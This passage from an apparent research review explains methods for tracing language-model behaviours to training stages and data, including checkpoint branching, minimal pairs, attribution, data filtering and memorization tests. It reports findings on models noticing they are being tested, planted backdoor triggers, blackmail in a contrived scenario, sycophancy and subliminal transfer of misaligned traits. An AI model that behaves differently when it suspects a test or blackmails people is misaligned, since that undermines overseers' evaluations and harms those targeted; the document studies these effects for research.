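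Branching from a checkpoint measures the effect of a change only from that checkpoint on. The pronoun experiment doesn't show what would have happened if the pronouns had been swapped from the start of training, or whether an early swap would have left a trace after training returned to the original text. Biderman and colleagues also reported only one branch for each model size and intervention length, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

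A restart can change more than the optimizer state. It can also change the learning-rate schedule, the random sampling and the position in the data, according to *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), which describes a speech-recognition project. The project team therefore treated every continuation as a separate experiment.

*Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) includes an experiment in which a mismatched optimizer would have reversed the conclusion. The experiment continued training a 31M language model in several ways, with seven runs of each, and compared their perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better). An unmodified control finished at 23.92 if it kept its optimizer state and at 23.27 if it started with a fresh optimizer. A branch with modified weights and a fresh optimizer finished at 23.54. The modification therefore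 did harm relative to the control with a fresh optimizer, but it would have seemed to help if compared with the control that kept its optimizer state.

Pythia, like Olmicro, makes it easy to avoid this problem because *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* has optimizer states for all 154 steps. Optimizer states have been harder to find for some other models. In *Optimizer and trainer states for OLMo-7B (Feb. 2024)*, the GitHub user rahuln (2025) asked where to get them after the listed links did not provide the files.

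The safest control is to rerun the original text alongside the modified branch. Using the released final model takes less compute, but new hardware or software could then account for any difference in results. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) followed a strict version of this protocol, in which the two branches shared a checkpoint, an optimizer state, a seed and a fixed sequence of batches. Before measuring anything, Truong ran the control twice on three test checkpoints and required the copies to match bit for bit in their weights, optimizer states and outputs. This is a stricter test than equal accuracy, because two runs that have diverged can still round to the same score.

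Truong ran three such pairs from each checkpoint, with different batches for each pair, to test a brief increase in weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. The effect was very consistent across pairs after 500 steps, but less consistent over longer continuations as noise built up. The model was a one-layer transformer learning to add numbers, so effects in a large language model may not stay measurable for the same number of steps. Exact replay is also much harder when thousands of chips train one model together.

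### Training minimal pairs from scratch

Studying the effect of a change that lasts for the whole run requires training a model from scratch. For example, a researcher who wants to know how a model behaves without any flattery in its training data can't branch from an existing checkpoint, because that checkpoint was already trained on plenty of it. The researcher needs a minimal pair, which is two full runs with one deliberate difference. Hubble provides ready-made pairs for memorization research, and studies of reward hacking use the same idea when they add a control run without the exploit.

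A released model can sometimes serve as one of the two models in a comparison. Ai2 (2026) trained Olmo Hybrid to compare with the existing Olmo 3 7B. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, trained a modified version of OLMo 2 1B for 100,000 steps, or 210 billion tokens, and used Ai2's model as the control. Their learning rate followed the original schedule for the first 90,000 steps and then decayed to zero. The two models are directly comparable up to step 90,000, but comparing them after that requires applying the same decay to the control.

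To save money, Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments in a single training run. They inserted facts about fictional entities, leaked benchmark answers and added triggers for bad behaviour, among other things, changing 1.8% of the text in total. Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies, and all five gave the expected results. They also continued training from existing checkpoints to test whether the experiments affected one another, and found the interactions negligible. Alignment researchers should repeat that test before relying on this method, because an experiment on flattery and another on dishonesty are more likely to interfere with each other than two experiments on unrelated facts.

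In a branch or a pair, the new text should replace an equal amount of old text, as it did in most of these experiments, so that both models train on the rest of the data in the same positions. Adding it on top would shift every later batch, and researchers disagree about how much position matters. Biderman and colleagues found that it made almost no difference to which passages Pythia could reproduce word for word. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, measured the probability the models assigned to each passage and found that, at the end of the first pass through the data, the models retained the most from the text they had trained on last. Lesci and colleagues suspect that the different measures and statistical methods explain the disagreement.

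### Chance differences between seeds

Even a perfect minimal pair can mislead, because retraining the same model with a new seed also changes it. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied this with ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14M to 410M parameters. Each new seed changed both the initial weights and how documents were grouped into batches, so comparing the seeds can't separate their effects.

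At a given size, the models mostly reached similar accuracy at similar points in training, but their individual answers varied much more. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a test has four equally common answers, two such models give the same answer only about 62% of the time. A difference between two models on one question is therefore very little evidence about the effect of the deliberate change.

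Results on the gender bias tests also varied a lot between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues think this reflects unreliable tests more than real differences in bias. CrowS-Pairs was one of these tests, which weakens that part of the pronoun result. Still, if each rise or fall were pure chance, the CrowS-Pairs score would have fallen at all four model sizes only one time in 16, and the WinoBias result was in the same direction.

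In two of the fifty runs, both at 410M, the loss spiked and accuracy dropped suddenly. Ten of the runs were at 410M, so 38% of the possible pairs of 410M models include at least one of the two. Statistics of the weights departed from the normal pattern long before the scores did, but van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final performance reliably, so stopping bad runs early would save little compute. A researcher should decide in advance how to handle a failed run and apply the same rule to the modified models and the controls. Otherwise they may be tempted to discard only the runs that spoil the result.

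Researchers know much less about chance variation in larger models. van der Wal and colleagues mention an earlier group that trained ten 7B models with different seeds, but those checkpoints are not public. For now, researchers who work above 410M have to measure it themselves. They can do this efficiently by training models in pairs, with the same seed for both models in a pair and a new seed for each pair. The average difference within pairs estimates the effect, and the spread of the differences shows how much of it could be chance.

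### Difference-in-differences

Sometimes a control starts from a different score than the model or text under study. Economists deal with this by comparing changes instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

Lesci and colleagues used difference-in-differences to estimate memorization in Pythia without training any models. Their treated group was text that the model trained on between two checkpoints, and their control group was text it never trained on. The invented numbers below illustrate the method with the share of tokens that a model predicts correctly.

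| Passages | Step 50,000 | Step 51,000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on between these steps | 41% | 49% | +8 points |
| Never trained on | 44% | 46% | +2 points |

The effect of training on the passages is 8 − 2 = 6 points. Looking only at the trained passages would give 8 points, which includes the model's general improvement. Comparing the groups only at step 51,000 would underestimate the effect at 3 points, because the trained passages were harder to begin with.

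The estimate depends on two assumptions. The first, called parallel trends, is that both groups would have improved equally if the model had trained on neither. Earlier checkpoints provide a partial check. If the groups scored 40% and 43% at step 49,000, the gap was steady at 3 points before the training, which supports the assumption. If the gap was already closing, some of the 6 points would probably have appeared anyway. The second assumption is that training on a passage has no effect before it happens. If the model has already seen a near-copy, it has learned part of the passage by step 50,000, and the estimate comes out too low.

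Lesci and colleagues applied this method to about 14,300 training passages and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 checkpoints. It estimates average memorization for each group of passages, but not how well the model memorized any single passage. The method also needs something inside the model that the training didn't affect. Held-out passages serve this purpose for memorization, but flattery is a general habit, so no group of users can serve as the control and the researcher needs a second model instead. If both models branch from the same checkpoint, their "before" scores are identical, and the formula reduces to the difference between their final scores.

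### What a fixed budget buys

Ai2 reports that training the 2.7B Olmicro model takes about a week on 16 of the eight-GPU machines that can each pretrain the 275M model in about a day:

275M: 24 hours × 8 GPUs = 192 GPU-hours

2.7B: 7 days × 24 hours × 16 machines × 8 GPUs = 21,504 GPU-hours

Training the larger model takes 112 times as much compute because it is about ten times the size and trains on twelve times as much text. One minimal pair at 2.7B takes about 43,000 GPU-hours. The table shows what the same amount of compute allows at each size, not counting testing and failed runs. The figures for the three middle sizes are rough interpolations from Ai2's two figures.

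| Model | GPU-hours per run | Full runs | Minimal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 275M | 192 | 224 | 112 |
| 450M | About 530 | 81 | 40 |
| 810M | About 1,800 | 23 | 11 |
| 1.4B | About 5,500 | 7 | 3 |
| 2.7B | 21,504 | 2 | 1 |

The number of pairs determines how small an effect the researcher can detect. Suppose the measured effect varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points (an invented figure). The 95% margin of error would be about 0.4 points with 112 pairs, 1.3 points with 11, and 5 points with three. With one pair, the researcher can't calculate a margin at all. Adding pairs doesn't make up for testing each model on too few prompts, a problem that matters most for rare behaviours.

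A budget of 5,000 GPU-hours would cover 13 pairs at 275M, four at 450M, one at 810M and none at the larger sizes. However, the small models may be unable to show the behaviour at all.

Branches reduce the compute needed for comparisons on larger models. Repeating the last 7% of pretraining takes about 1,500 GPU-hours at 2.7B, so 14 pairs of branches use as much compute as one pair trained from scratch. A group with 12,000 GPU-hours could sensibly train 15 pairs from scratch at 275M, then run two pairs of 7% branches at 2.7B to see whether the effect has the same direction. A late change may have less effect than one that lasts the whole run, so the group should also run the same branches at 275M. Each of these takes about 13 GPU-hours, and the remaining GPU-hours would be enough for eight pairs.

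## Tracing a behaviour to a training stage and its data

Researchers can trace a behaviour to its cause in four steps. They find the training stage where the behaviour changes, examine that stage's data, predict how changing the data would alter the behaviour, and then make the change and retrain. The first two steps only identify a possible cause. Bharadwaj and Kirk completed these two steps in their study of test awareness in Olmo 3.

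### Finding the stage

Bharadwaj and Kirk took their 444 prompts from five safety benchmarks and sampled eight answers to each prompt. A language model then judged whether the reasoning in each answer mentioned that the prompt might be a test.

Early in training, a low rate can mean that the model can't yet do what the measurement requires. At step 0, none of Olmo 3's answers contained a properly marked chain of reasoning. By the end of pretraining, 68% did, so the low rate of test remarks at that point, about 1.2%, was informative.

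The rate rose in SFT and then fell sharply in DPO, but Ai2 released only one DPO checkpoint, so nobody can tell when in that stage the fall happened. Bharadwaj and Kirk tested ten RLVR checkpoints, from step 50 to step 2,300, and found that the rate rose about 1.5-fold on average. On Fortress, the benchmark with the most realistic prompts, it at least doubled. The rise was uneven, but the rates on the five benchmarks went up and down together, which suggests a general tendency rather than a quirk of one set of prompts.

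They also checked whether the remark went along with safer behaviour. They used Fortress prompts for which some answers contained the remark and others didn't, and compared refusal rates within each prompt to avoid comparing easy prompts with hard ones. The gap in refusal rates seemed to widen during RLVR, but it varied a lot from checkpoint to checkpoint.

### Examining the data

The 6,735 safety prompts that Bharadwaj and Kirk checked in the SFT data also appear in the DPO data. The remark appears in 21% of the SFT answers, written by DeepSeek-R1, but in only 8% of the preferred DPO answers, written by Qwen3-32B, and 1.6% of the rejected ones, written by the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Because the prompts are the same, the differences must come from the models that wrote the answers.

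The SFT figure fits the rise in SFT, but the DPO figures point the wrong way. In its standard form, DPO trains the model to increase the margin

*m* = log [π(*y*⁺) / π₀(*y*⁺)] − log [π(*y*⁻) / π₀(*y*⁻)]

where *y*⁺ is the preferred answer, *y*⁻ is the rejected one, and π and π₀ are the probabilities under the model in training and the model at the start of DPO. A remark that is five times as common in preferred answers should therefore become more common. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that it became rarer because most of the preferred answers lacked it, and 8% is well below 21%. That would make sense if DPO worked by imitation, but the margin depends on how the two answers differ. Some other difference between them, such as length, may have mattered more. A researcher could test this by rerunning DPO without the pairs in which only the preferred answer contains the remark.

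Another limitation is that Bharadwaj and Kirk measured checkpoints of the 32B model but examined the datasets labelled for the 7B model. If the two sizes trained on similar answers, as they may have, the conclusion that Olmo 3 partly copied the remark from DeepSeek-R1 would stand. Someone should repeat the count on the 32B data before relying on that conclusion.

The checkpoints show that the remark spread during RLVR but not why, and the trace stops there because the rollouts are unreleased. With the rollouts and their rewards, a researcher could calculate the average advantage of answers that contain the remark. A positive average would mean that training was reinforcing the remark or something that often accompanies it, such as longer reasoning. An average near zero would suggest that the remark spread as a side effect of other changes.

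Even when a dataset is complete and public, searching it for the source of a behaviour can turn up almost nothing. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) tracked which products Olmo 3 7B chooses when asked to pick one. For a sauce, the base model chose pesto in 5% of answers, rising to 27% after SFT and 67% after DPO, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. The study also looked at brands, and across all 260,000 DPO pairs, the brand that the model came to pick was named three times in the preferred answers and once in the rejected ones. The model can't have learned much from four mentions, so it probably learned the preference from less direct patterns in the answers.

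Researchers can narrow down the source by retraining on one part of the data at a time. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3 7B agreed with mistaken users more than twice as often after DPO. The DPO set has 125,000 pairs of a Qwen3-32B answer and a Qwen3-0.6B answer, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. The researchers trained one copy of the SFT model on only the Qwen pairs and another on only the GPT-judged pairs. The Qwen pairs produced more of this agreement, although nobody had chosen them for anything related to flattery.

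### Predicting what a model will learn

Goodfire's predictive data debugging, described in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), is meant to find such patterns before DPO begins. It runs the preferred and rejected answers through the model and records the model's internal activity. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks this activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something recognizable, such as a refusal or bold text. The method groups features that tend to be active together, and groups answer pairs that involve similar concepts. It then compares how often each concept appears in the preferred and rejected answers.

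Suppose (the numbers are invented) that refusals appear in 20% of preferred answers about weapons and 50% of rejected ones, a difference of −30 points. In the rest of the dataset the difference is −5 points. Subtracting this from −30 gives refusals about weapons a score of −25, so the method predicts that the model will refuse these requests less often after DPO. The subtraction matters because preferred answers are often longer and so contain more of almost everything.

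Bhalla and colleagues tested the predictions on Llama 3.1 8B, which they trained on Dolci, Olmo 3's post-training data. The predicted changes explained 90% of the variation in the actual changes across groups of features (*R*² = 0.9). A second version of the method, which predicts changes for particular kinds of prompt, had an *R*² of only 0.58. Many of those kinds make up about 0.1% of the data, so DPO may barely affect them. Both figures come from prompts in Dolci, so they are weaker evidence of how the model will respond to unfamiliar requests. The basic rule also does not always hold. In Olmo 3, the remark about tests became rarer after DPO even though it was more common in preferred answers.

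The method found real problems in Dolci. In some pairs, the prompt wraps a harmful request in a fictional story, the preferred answer complies, and the rejected answer refuses. As predicted, the Llama model refused fewer harmful requests after DPO. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* also describes a problem that safety teams would be unlikely to test for: a group of pairs in which the preferred answers are fan fiction about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond.

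### Making the change and retraining

Bhalla and colleagues tried four ways to keep a model from learning an unwanted trait during DPO:

- Data filtering removes the examples or individual tokens that express the trait.
- Reward shaping changes the reward from *r* to *r* − *λs*, where *s* measures how strongly an answer expresses the trait and *λ* sets the size of the correction. A negative *λ* encourages the trait instead.
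- Activation steering shifts the model's internal activity towards the trait during training, so that the weights have less reason to change in that direction.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for the trait during training. The model can then attribute the trait to the instruction, which is absent in normal use.

They first tested these methods on traits they had planted. One was a habit of talking about goblins, which they wrote into 5% of the SFT examples and 5% of the DPO pairs. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half its answers to a set of benchmark prompts. All four methods greatly reduced this habit. Filtering tokens worked less well for traits that spread across a whole answer, such as cheerfulness.

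Restoring refusals was a harder test, because nobody had introduced the fault deliberately. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Bhalla and colleagues tried it on Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3.1 32B, and Llama 3.1 at 8B and 70B, so the result has some support across model sizes and families. The models also kept much of the accuracy they had gained from DPO. Inoculation prompting didn't give consistent improvements here.

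The fixes were much weaker for narrow traits. Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop the Llama model from praising users' nonsensical physics theories, writing the questionable fan fiction, recognizing which benchmark a question came from, and inventing links on sensitive topics. Only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable, and it was partial. Filtering out the fan fiction pairs left much of the behaviour in place, and they later found a larger group of similar examples in the SFT data. The stage they had traced the behaviour to had amplified it, but an earlier stage had introduced it.

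An earlier Goodfire experiment on OLMo 2 7B shows why it helps to try more than one change. DPO had made the model comply with some harmful requests it used to refuse. Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* reports that removing the DPO pairs flagged by a probe (a simple classifier of the model's internal activity) and retraining reduced this behaviour by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs instead reduced it by 78%. Goodfire has a commercial interest in these methods, which it is building into a product for model developers, but others can check the results because Dolci and the Olmo checkpoints are public. Leon Bergen, one of the researchers, told Ai2 (2026) that his team could change one component of the pipeline and compare the outcome with Ai2's official checkpoints.

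### Tracing an ability to the pretraining text

Post-training datasets are small enough to retrain on repeatedly, but pretraining datasets are too large for this, so researchers often estimate the influence of each document instead. This approach is called training-data attribution. A common version compares gradients, which describe how the model's weights would change to make a given text more likely. If a document and the correct answer to a test question have similar gradients, training on the document should help the model answer the question, and if the gradients point in opposite directions, it should make the model worse at answering it.

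Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, used this approach to study Olmo 3 7B's understanding of everyday social situations. Scores for individual documents are noisy, so the researchers averaged them over regions of the pretraining data. An automatic classifier had sorted the web text into 24 topics and 24 formats, and each of the 576 combinations was a region, such as literature in question-and-answer forum format. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each region, 5.7 million in total, because an ordinary random sample would have contained very few documents from the smaller regions.

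Four benchmarks supplied the test questions. SocialIQA asks about people's motives and reactions, ARC-Challenge tests scientific reasoning, and two parts of MMLU test knowledge of social science and of science and mathematics. The influential regions for SocialIQA included literature, social life and customer support, which all had positive scores, whereas documentation mattered most for the other three benchmarks. The highest-scoring region for SocialIQA combined literature with customer support. This odd category averaged only 245 words per document, contained a lot of dialogue, and had negative scores on the other three benchmarks.

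To test these estimates, Matlin and colleagues used machine unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose what it learned from chosen documents while trying to preserve everything else. For each topic, they unlearned the documents with the highest influence scores and, in a separate run, random documents from the same topic. They repeated this with three seeds, for 72 comparisons per benchmark. If the estimates are right, unlearning the influential documents should hurt benchmark performance more than unlearning the random ones. The table uses figures from the project's website, *Capability Provenance in Language Models*.

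| Benchmark | Extra loss of accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social science | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The test clearly supports the attribution only for SocialIQA. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning random documents did slightly more damage than unlearning the documents identified as influential. Unlearning is also an imperfect substitute for leaving documents out of pretraining, because it can damage related abilities that the model learned from other text. Matlin and colleagues are repeating the study on two other 7B models with public training data to test whether the results hold across model families.

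The whole study took about 37,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 43,000 for a minimal pair of 2.7B Olmicro models, though the GPUs may not be comparable. *Concept Influence*, from FAR.AI, found that simple probes approximate gradient-based attribution and run more than 20 times faster, with competitive results when the training data resembles the test data. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* reports that an example's influence can change during training and even switch from helpful to harmful. Scores from a finished model may therefore not reflect the effect a document had when the model first trained on it.

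### When removing the suspect data fails

If attribution works, removing the highest-scoring examples should reduce a behaviour more than removing the same number at random. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tested this on seven behaviours that Olmo 3 7B shows after SFT, including bold formatting, refusals, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They trained on about 25,000 examples, 1% of the SFT data, using LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the model's weights and training a small number of added ones. They scored every example with several attribution methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained.

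Refusals were the only behaviour that fell clearly more when the highest-scoring examples were removed than when random examples were removed. Phrases about feelings being valid appeared in about 0.2% of the examples, yet the model used them just as often after the highest-scoring 10% of examples were removed. Deleting every bold marker from the training data didn't change the share of answers with bold text. Training only on coding problems still produced most of the behaviours.

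Attribution did work on a different dataset. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and a model trained on the mixture misbehaved in 19% of its answers to unrelated questions. Removing a random half of the examples reduced this to 14%, while removing the half that a language model had scored as most suspicious reduced it to zero. Unlike the ordinary SFT data, this dataset had one clearly separate source of bad behaviour.

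Their preferred explanation is that Olmo 3 had already learned most of the seven behaviours in midtraining, which included a lot of assistant-style text, so almost any SFT data would bring them out together. This is plausible, but the small training run limits the evidence. Only 49% of the resulting model's answers passed a basic check that they were usable assistant replies, compared with 98% for Ai2's official SFT model. Bhalla and colleagues had more success with bold text and other formatting that Llama acquired in DPO. Filtering tokens or shaping the reward made this formatting almost as infrequent as it was after SFT, though targeting one kind usually reduced the others too.

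Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reported that most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits came from pretraining and SFT together rather than from reinforcement learning. The natural remedy was to remove SFT answers that showed an unwanted trait, but this often failed. In June 2026, Engels and Nanda investigated why by combining parts of Gemini's and Olmo 3's post-training, and reported the work in Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*.

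Engels and Nanda studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. It expresses negative emotion when users keep telling it that it's wrong, it doubts that the year is 2026, and it blackmails someone in a contrived scenario. They fine-tuned the base model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, changing only the teacher, the model that wrote the answers. When the teacher was Gemini 3.1 Pro, the student doubted the date and blackmailed someone. Both traits largely disappeared when the answers came from Olmo 3's own dataset, where QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had written them, so the answers caused the difference. Negative emotion depended much less on the teacher.

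Engels and Nanda then picked out the 734 prompts for which either teacher's answer mentioned a date, and changed the training data only there.

| The 734 prompts about dates | The other prompts | Does the student doubt the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini answers | Olmo answers | Yes |
| Olmo answers | Gemini answers | No |
| Removed | Gemini answers | Yes, almost as much as before |

With the 734 prompts removed, the student still had more than 9,000 other answers by Gemini to generalize from, and it reproduced Gemini's behaviour. Replacing the removed answers with Olmo's gave it direct examples of a different response. When filtering out data doesn't remove a trait, that data could still be a cause, because several parts of a dataset may each be enough to produce the trait. Rewriting the suspect answers looks like a more promising way to fix a model than deleting them, which fits Goodfire's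 result with swapped labels.

The evidence on blackmail is less clear. The same pattern appeared for 540 prompts that led to role-play, and Engels and Nanda think Gemini's tendency to role-play explains the blackmail. But almost every other change they tried also affected the blackmail rate. Using Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts that involved refusals increased it. Olmo 3 itself almost never identifies the opportunity for blackmail, so its good behaviour may only reflect a lack of ability.

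Outsiders can't rerun these experiments because Gemini's base model is not public. Conmy's *Open distillation of hereditary traits* instead fine-tunes student models on answers from teacher models that anyone can download, such as Gemma 3 27B, which is prone to negative emotion. This setup reproduced the transfer of negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship, even after filtering.

### Subliminal learning

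One possible explanation for failed filtering is subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data that seems unrelated to it. In a 2025 experiment published by Anthropic, a teacher with a preference for owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on them developed a stronger preference for owls. The effect also occurred with other animals, with code instead of numbers, and with misaligned teachers, but mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model. Researchers dispute how general the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it arises from the use of LoRA.

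Subliminal learning probably doesn't explain the Gemini results. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different random weights, and students also moved towards the behaviour of two unrelated teachers, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. A November experiment provides similar evidence. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, koghuashvili (2026) used a Qwen teacher that favoured gambles and sometimes rationalized its choices. Students from the Gemma and Llama families learned to rationalize too. Qwen students learned it even from dilemmas that allowed either choice, so no answer in their training data broke a rule. In cases like these, the answers may show mild signs of the trait, in tone or style of reasoning, that a filter doesn't recognize.

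When the transfer is subliminal, reading the data won't reveal it, and gradients are one of the few remaining ways to trace it. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested three gradient-based methods on three models. The methods identified the responsible data in some settings but not reliably, and removing individual tokens worked better than removing whole examples.

In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda made the problem easier to study by planting the traits. In November 2026 they tested their method, GradDiff, on Phantom Transfer, a collection of datasets from teachers with a planted trait and from clean teachers. GradDiff identified the planted trait without being told what to look for, whereas an ordinary filter needs a description of it. But a developer with an unexplained behaviour has no planted trait to check the answer against, and often no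 clean version of the data. Engels and Nanda still don't know which examples are responsible for the traits that Gemini's students inherited, once the obvious examples are removed.

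## Memorization findings tested at larger scale

Researchers have studied memorization in open suites for longer than fine-tuning side effects or reward hacking, so they have retested more of the early findings. Most of those findings came from Pythia. The later suites have larger models or much more training text, and one of them, Hubble, was built specifically for memorization research.

### What the standard test measures

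In the standard test, a model continues the first *k* tokens of a training passage, choosing the most probable token at each step. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, a follow-up to the Pythia paper, used a prompt of 32 tokens and compared the next 32 with the original, position by position:

memorization score = number of matching tokens / 32

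A passage counts as memorized only if its score is 1. This cut-off has some basis in the data. In all the models that Chen, Han and Miyao tested in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026), most passages scored low and a distinct group scored exactly 1.

Running a whole dataset through a model takes about a third as much compute as training on it. To save compute, Biderman and colleagues tested only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token training sequence, or about 3% of the text.

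The standard test counts some text that the model could have guessed. For example, a model may correctly continue a list of consecutive numbers it has never seen. Lesci and colleagues point out that the test assumes the model would have failed without training on the passage, which is reasonable for long, complex passages but not for short, simple ones. Instead of assuming this, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) compares the probability that OLMo 2 generates Wikipedia passages with the probability that it generates 4,988 control passages it never trained on. The threshold for memorization is set so that only about 0.08% of the control passages exceed it. By this measure, the memorization rate is higher for 50-token continuations than for 10-token ones. The standard test would give the opposite order, because 50 tokens are harder to match exactly. Presumably the threshold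 has to be very high for short continuations because the model can guess so many of them.

The test also misses a lot. One extra word near the start of the model's answer puts every later token out of position, and a model that has learned a passage's facts but words them differently scores close to zero. Even for exact wording, the result depends on the measure. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted Wikipedia passages into the training data of an 8B model. Four copies were enough to make a passage measurably more probable, but exact reproduction didn't rise measurably until there were 16 copies.

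### Larger models memorize more

By 2022, researchers had found more memorization in larger models, both in the GPT-Neo family and in small training experiments. The same pattern appeared in Pythia, which avoids the differences in training data that had made the GPT-Neo result doubtful. The figures from Biderman and colleagues imply that the 70M model memorized about a fifth as many passages as the 12B model, and the 1.4B model about 60% as many. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) continued training Pythia models on new material, with three seeds per size, and found that larger models memorized the material faster but were slower to generalize correctly from it.

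Chen and colleagues extended the comparison to 20 models in six families, with up to 300,000 passages from each category of a family's training data. The table shows how many passages the smallest and largest models in each family memorized. Counts are comparable only within a row, because some families' data has many more categories than others.

| Family | Smallest model tested | Largest model tested | Ratio |
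|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 2,278 (160M) | 10,647 (12B) | 4.7 |
| First OLMo | 5,785 (1B) | 11,287 (7B) | 2.0 |
| OLMo 2 | 39,219 (1B) | 96,284 (32B) | 2.5 |
| Olmo 3 | About 164,000 (7B) | About 245,000 (32B) | 1.5 |
| OpenLLaMA | 22,855 (3B) | 31,365 (13B) | 1.4 |
| StarCoder (code only) | About 427,000 (1B) | 524,708 (7B) | 1.2 |

Chen and colleagues describe the rise in memorization with model size as close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. This description fits Pythia less well, because the 12B model memorized only 1% more passages than the 6.9B model. The evidence that memorization rises with model size is much more reliable than the estimate of how fast it rises.

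Larger models also memorize proportionally more ordinary prose, which rose from 5.5% of memorized text in the 1B Pythia model to 8.6% in the 12B model. Code and other highly structured text is the easiest to memorize and makes up about three quarters of what Pythia memorized.

The memorization rate differs by up to 100 times between families, far more than it does between sizes. StarCoder memorized nearly 10% of the sampled passages, and the first OLMo had the lowest rate. More capable models don't necessarily memorize a larger share of their data. Olmo 3 has a lower rate than OLMo 2 at the same sizes, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its larger training set. The two families also differ in what they trained on and when, which may also affect the rate. The 7B OLMo 2 model memorized 14,803 passages from Flan, a collection of instructions and answers, while the first 7B OLMo memorized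 92 from its own version. One possible reason is that OLMo 2 trained on Flan in midtraining, near the end of training.

Hubble provides the cleanest comparison of model sizes, because its 1B and 8B models trained on the same text with the same number of copies of each inserted passage. The 8B model memorized more on every task and needed fewer copies to do so. The finding therefore holds for models up to 32B and across model families, but the memorization rate measured in one family does not reliably predict the rate in another.

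### Predicting which passages a model will memorize

Suppose a developer wants to make sure that a large model won't memorize certain private documents. It would be convenient to train a small model on the same data first and check whether that model memorized them. Biderman and colleagues tested this idea by using smaller Pythia models to predict what the 12B model would memorize. Two numbers describe the quality of such a prediction:

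precision = passages memorized by both models / passages memorized by the small model

recall = passages memorized by both models / passages memorized by the large model

If the 12B model memorized 1,000 passages, the 70M model would memorize about 206, and 197 of these would be among the 1,000. As a predictor of what the 12B model memorizes, the 70M model thus has a precision of 197/206, or 0.956. Its recall is 197/1,000, or 0.197, because it would miss the other 803 passages.

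Biderman and colleagues also tried to predict the finished 12B model's memorization from its own earlier checkpoints. They used only passages from the first 16% of training for these predictions, because the earliest checkpoint had been trained only on that data. The table includes rough compute figures, assuming compute is proportional to parameters times tokens.

| Predictor | Compute, as a share of the full 12B run | Precision | Recall |
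|---|---|---|---|
| 70M, finished | Under 1% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| 410M, finished | 3% | 0.940 | 0.401 |
| 1.4B, finished | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 12B checkpoint | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 6.9B, finished | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12B checkpoint | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 12B checkpoint | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

The developer needs high recall, because a missed passage could mean an expensive model that leaks private text. If the small model has memorized a document, the large one almost certainly will too, but a document's absence from the small model's memory is only weak evidence that the large one won't memorize it. For about the same compute, fully training a smaller model gives better recall than stopping the large one early, but recall above 0.9 required most of the large model's full run. An earlier draft of the study reported much higher recall for the checkpoints because of an error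 in the analysis code.

It is unclear how accurately a smaller model could predict which passages a 12B model memorizes. A second 12B model trained with a different seed would probably memorize a somewhat different set. PolyPythias includes models trained with different seeds, but only up to 410M parameters, so it can't show how much the sets would differ at 12B. If two 12B models shared only 85% of their memorized passages, the 6.9B model's recall of 0.795 would be close to the best achievable.

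Average memorization across a group of passages is easier to predict from smaller models. Lesci and colleagues used difference-in-differences to estimate how much training on a group of passages raised the probability that the model assigned to them. The pattern of this effect over training in the 410M model correlated strongly with that in the 12B model. The 70M and 160M models were worse predictors, perhaps because their training was unstable.

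The estimates also show that memorization fades. Just after the model trains on a passage, memorization is strongest when the learning rate is high. Later updates erase part of it, until it levels off after about 25,000 steps. For many groups of passages, no memorization was detectable at the end of the first pass through the data. In the 70M model, it never lasted beyond the step in which it appeared.

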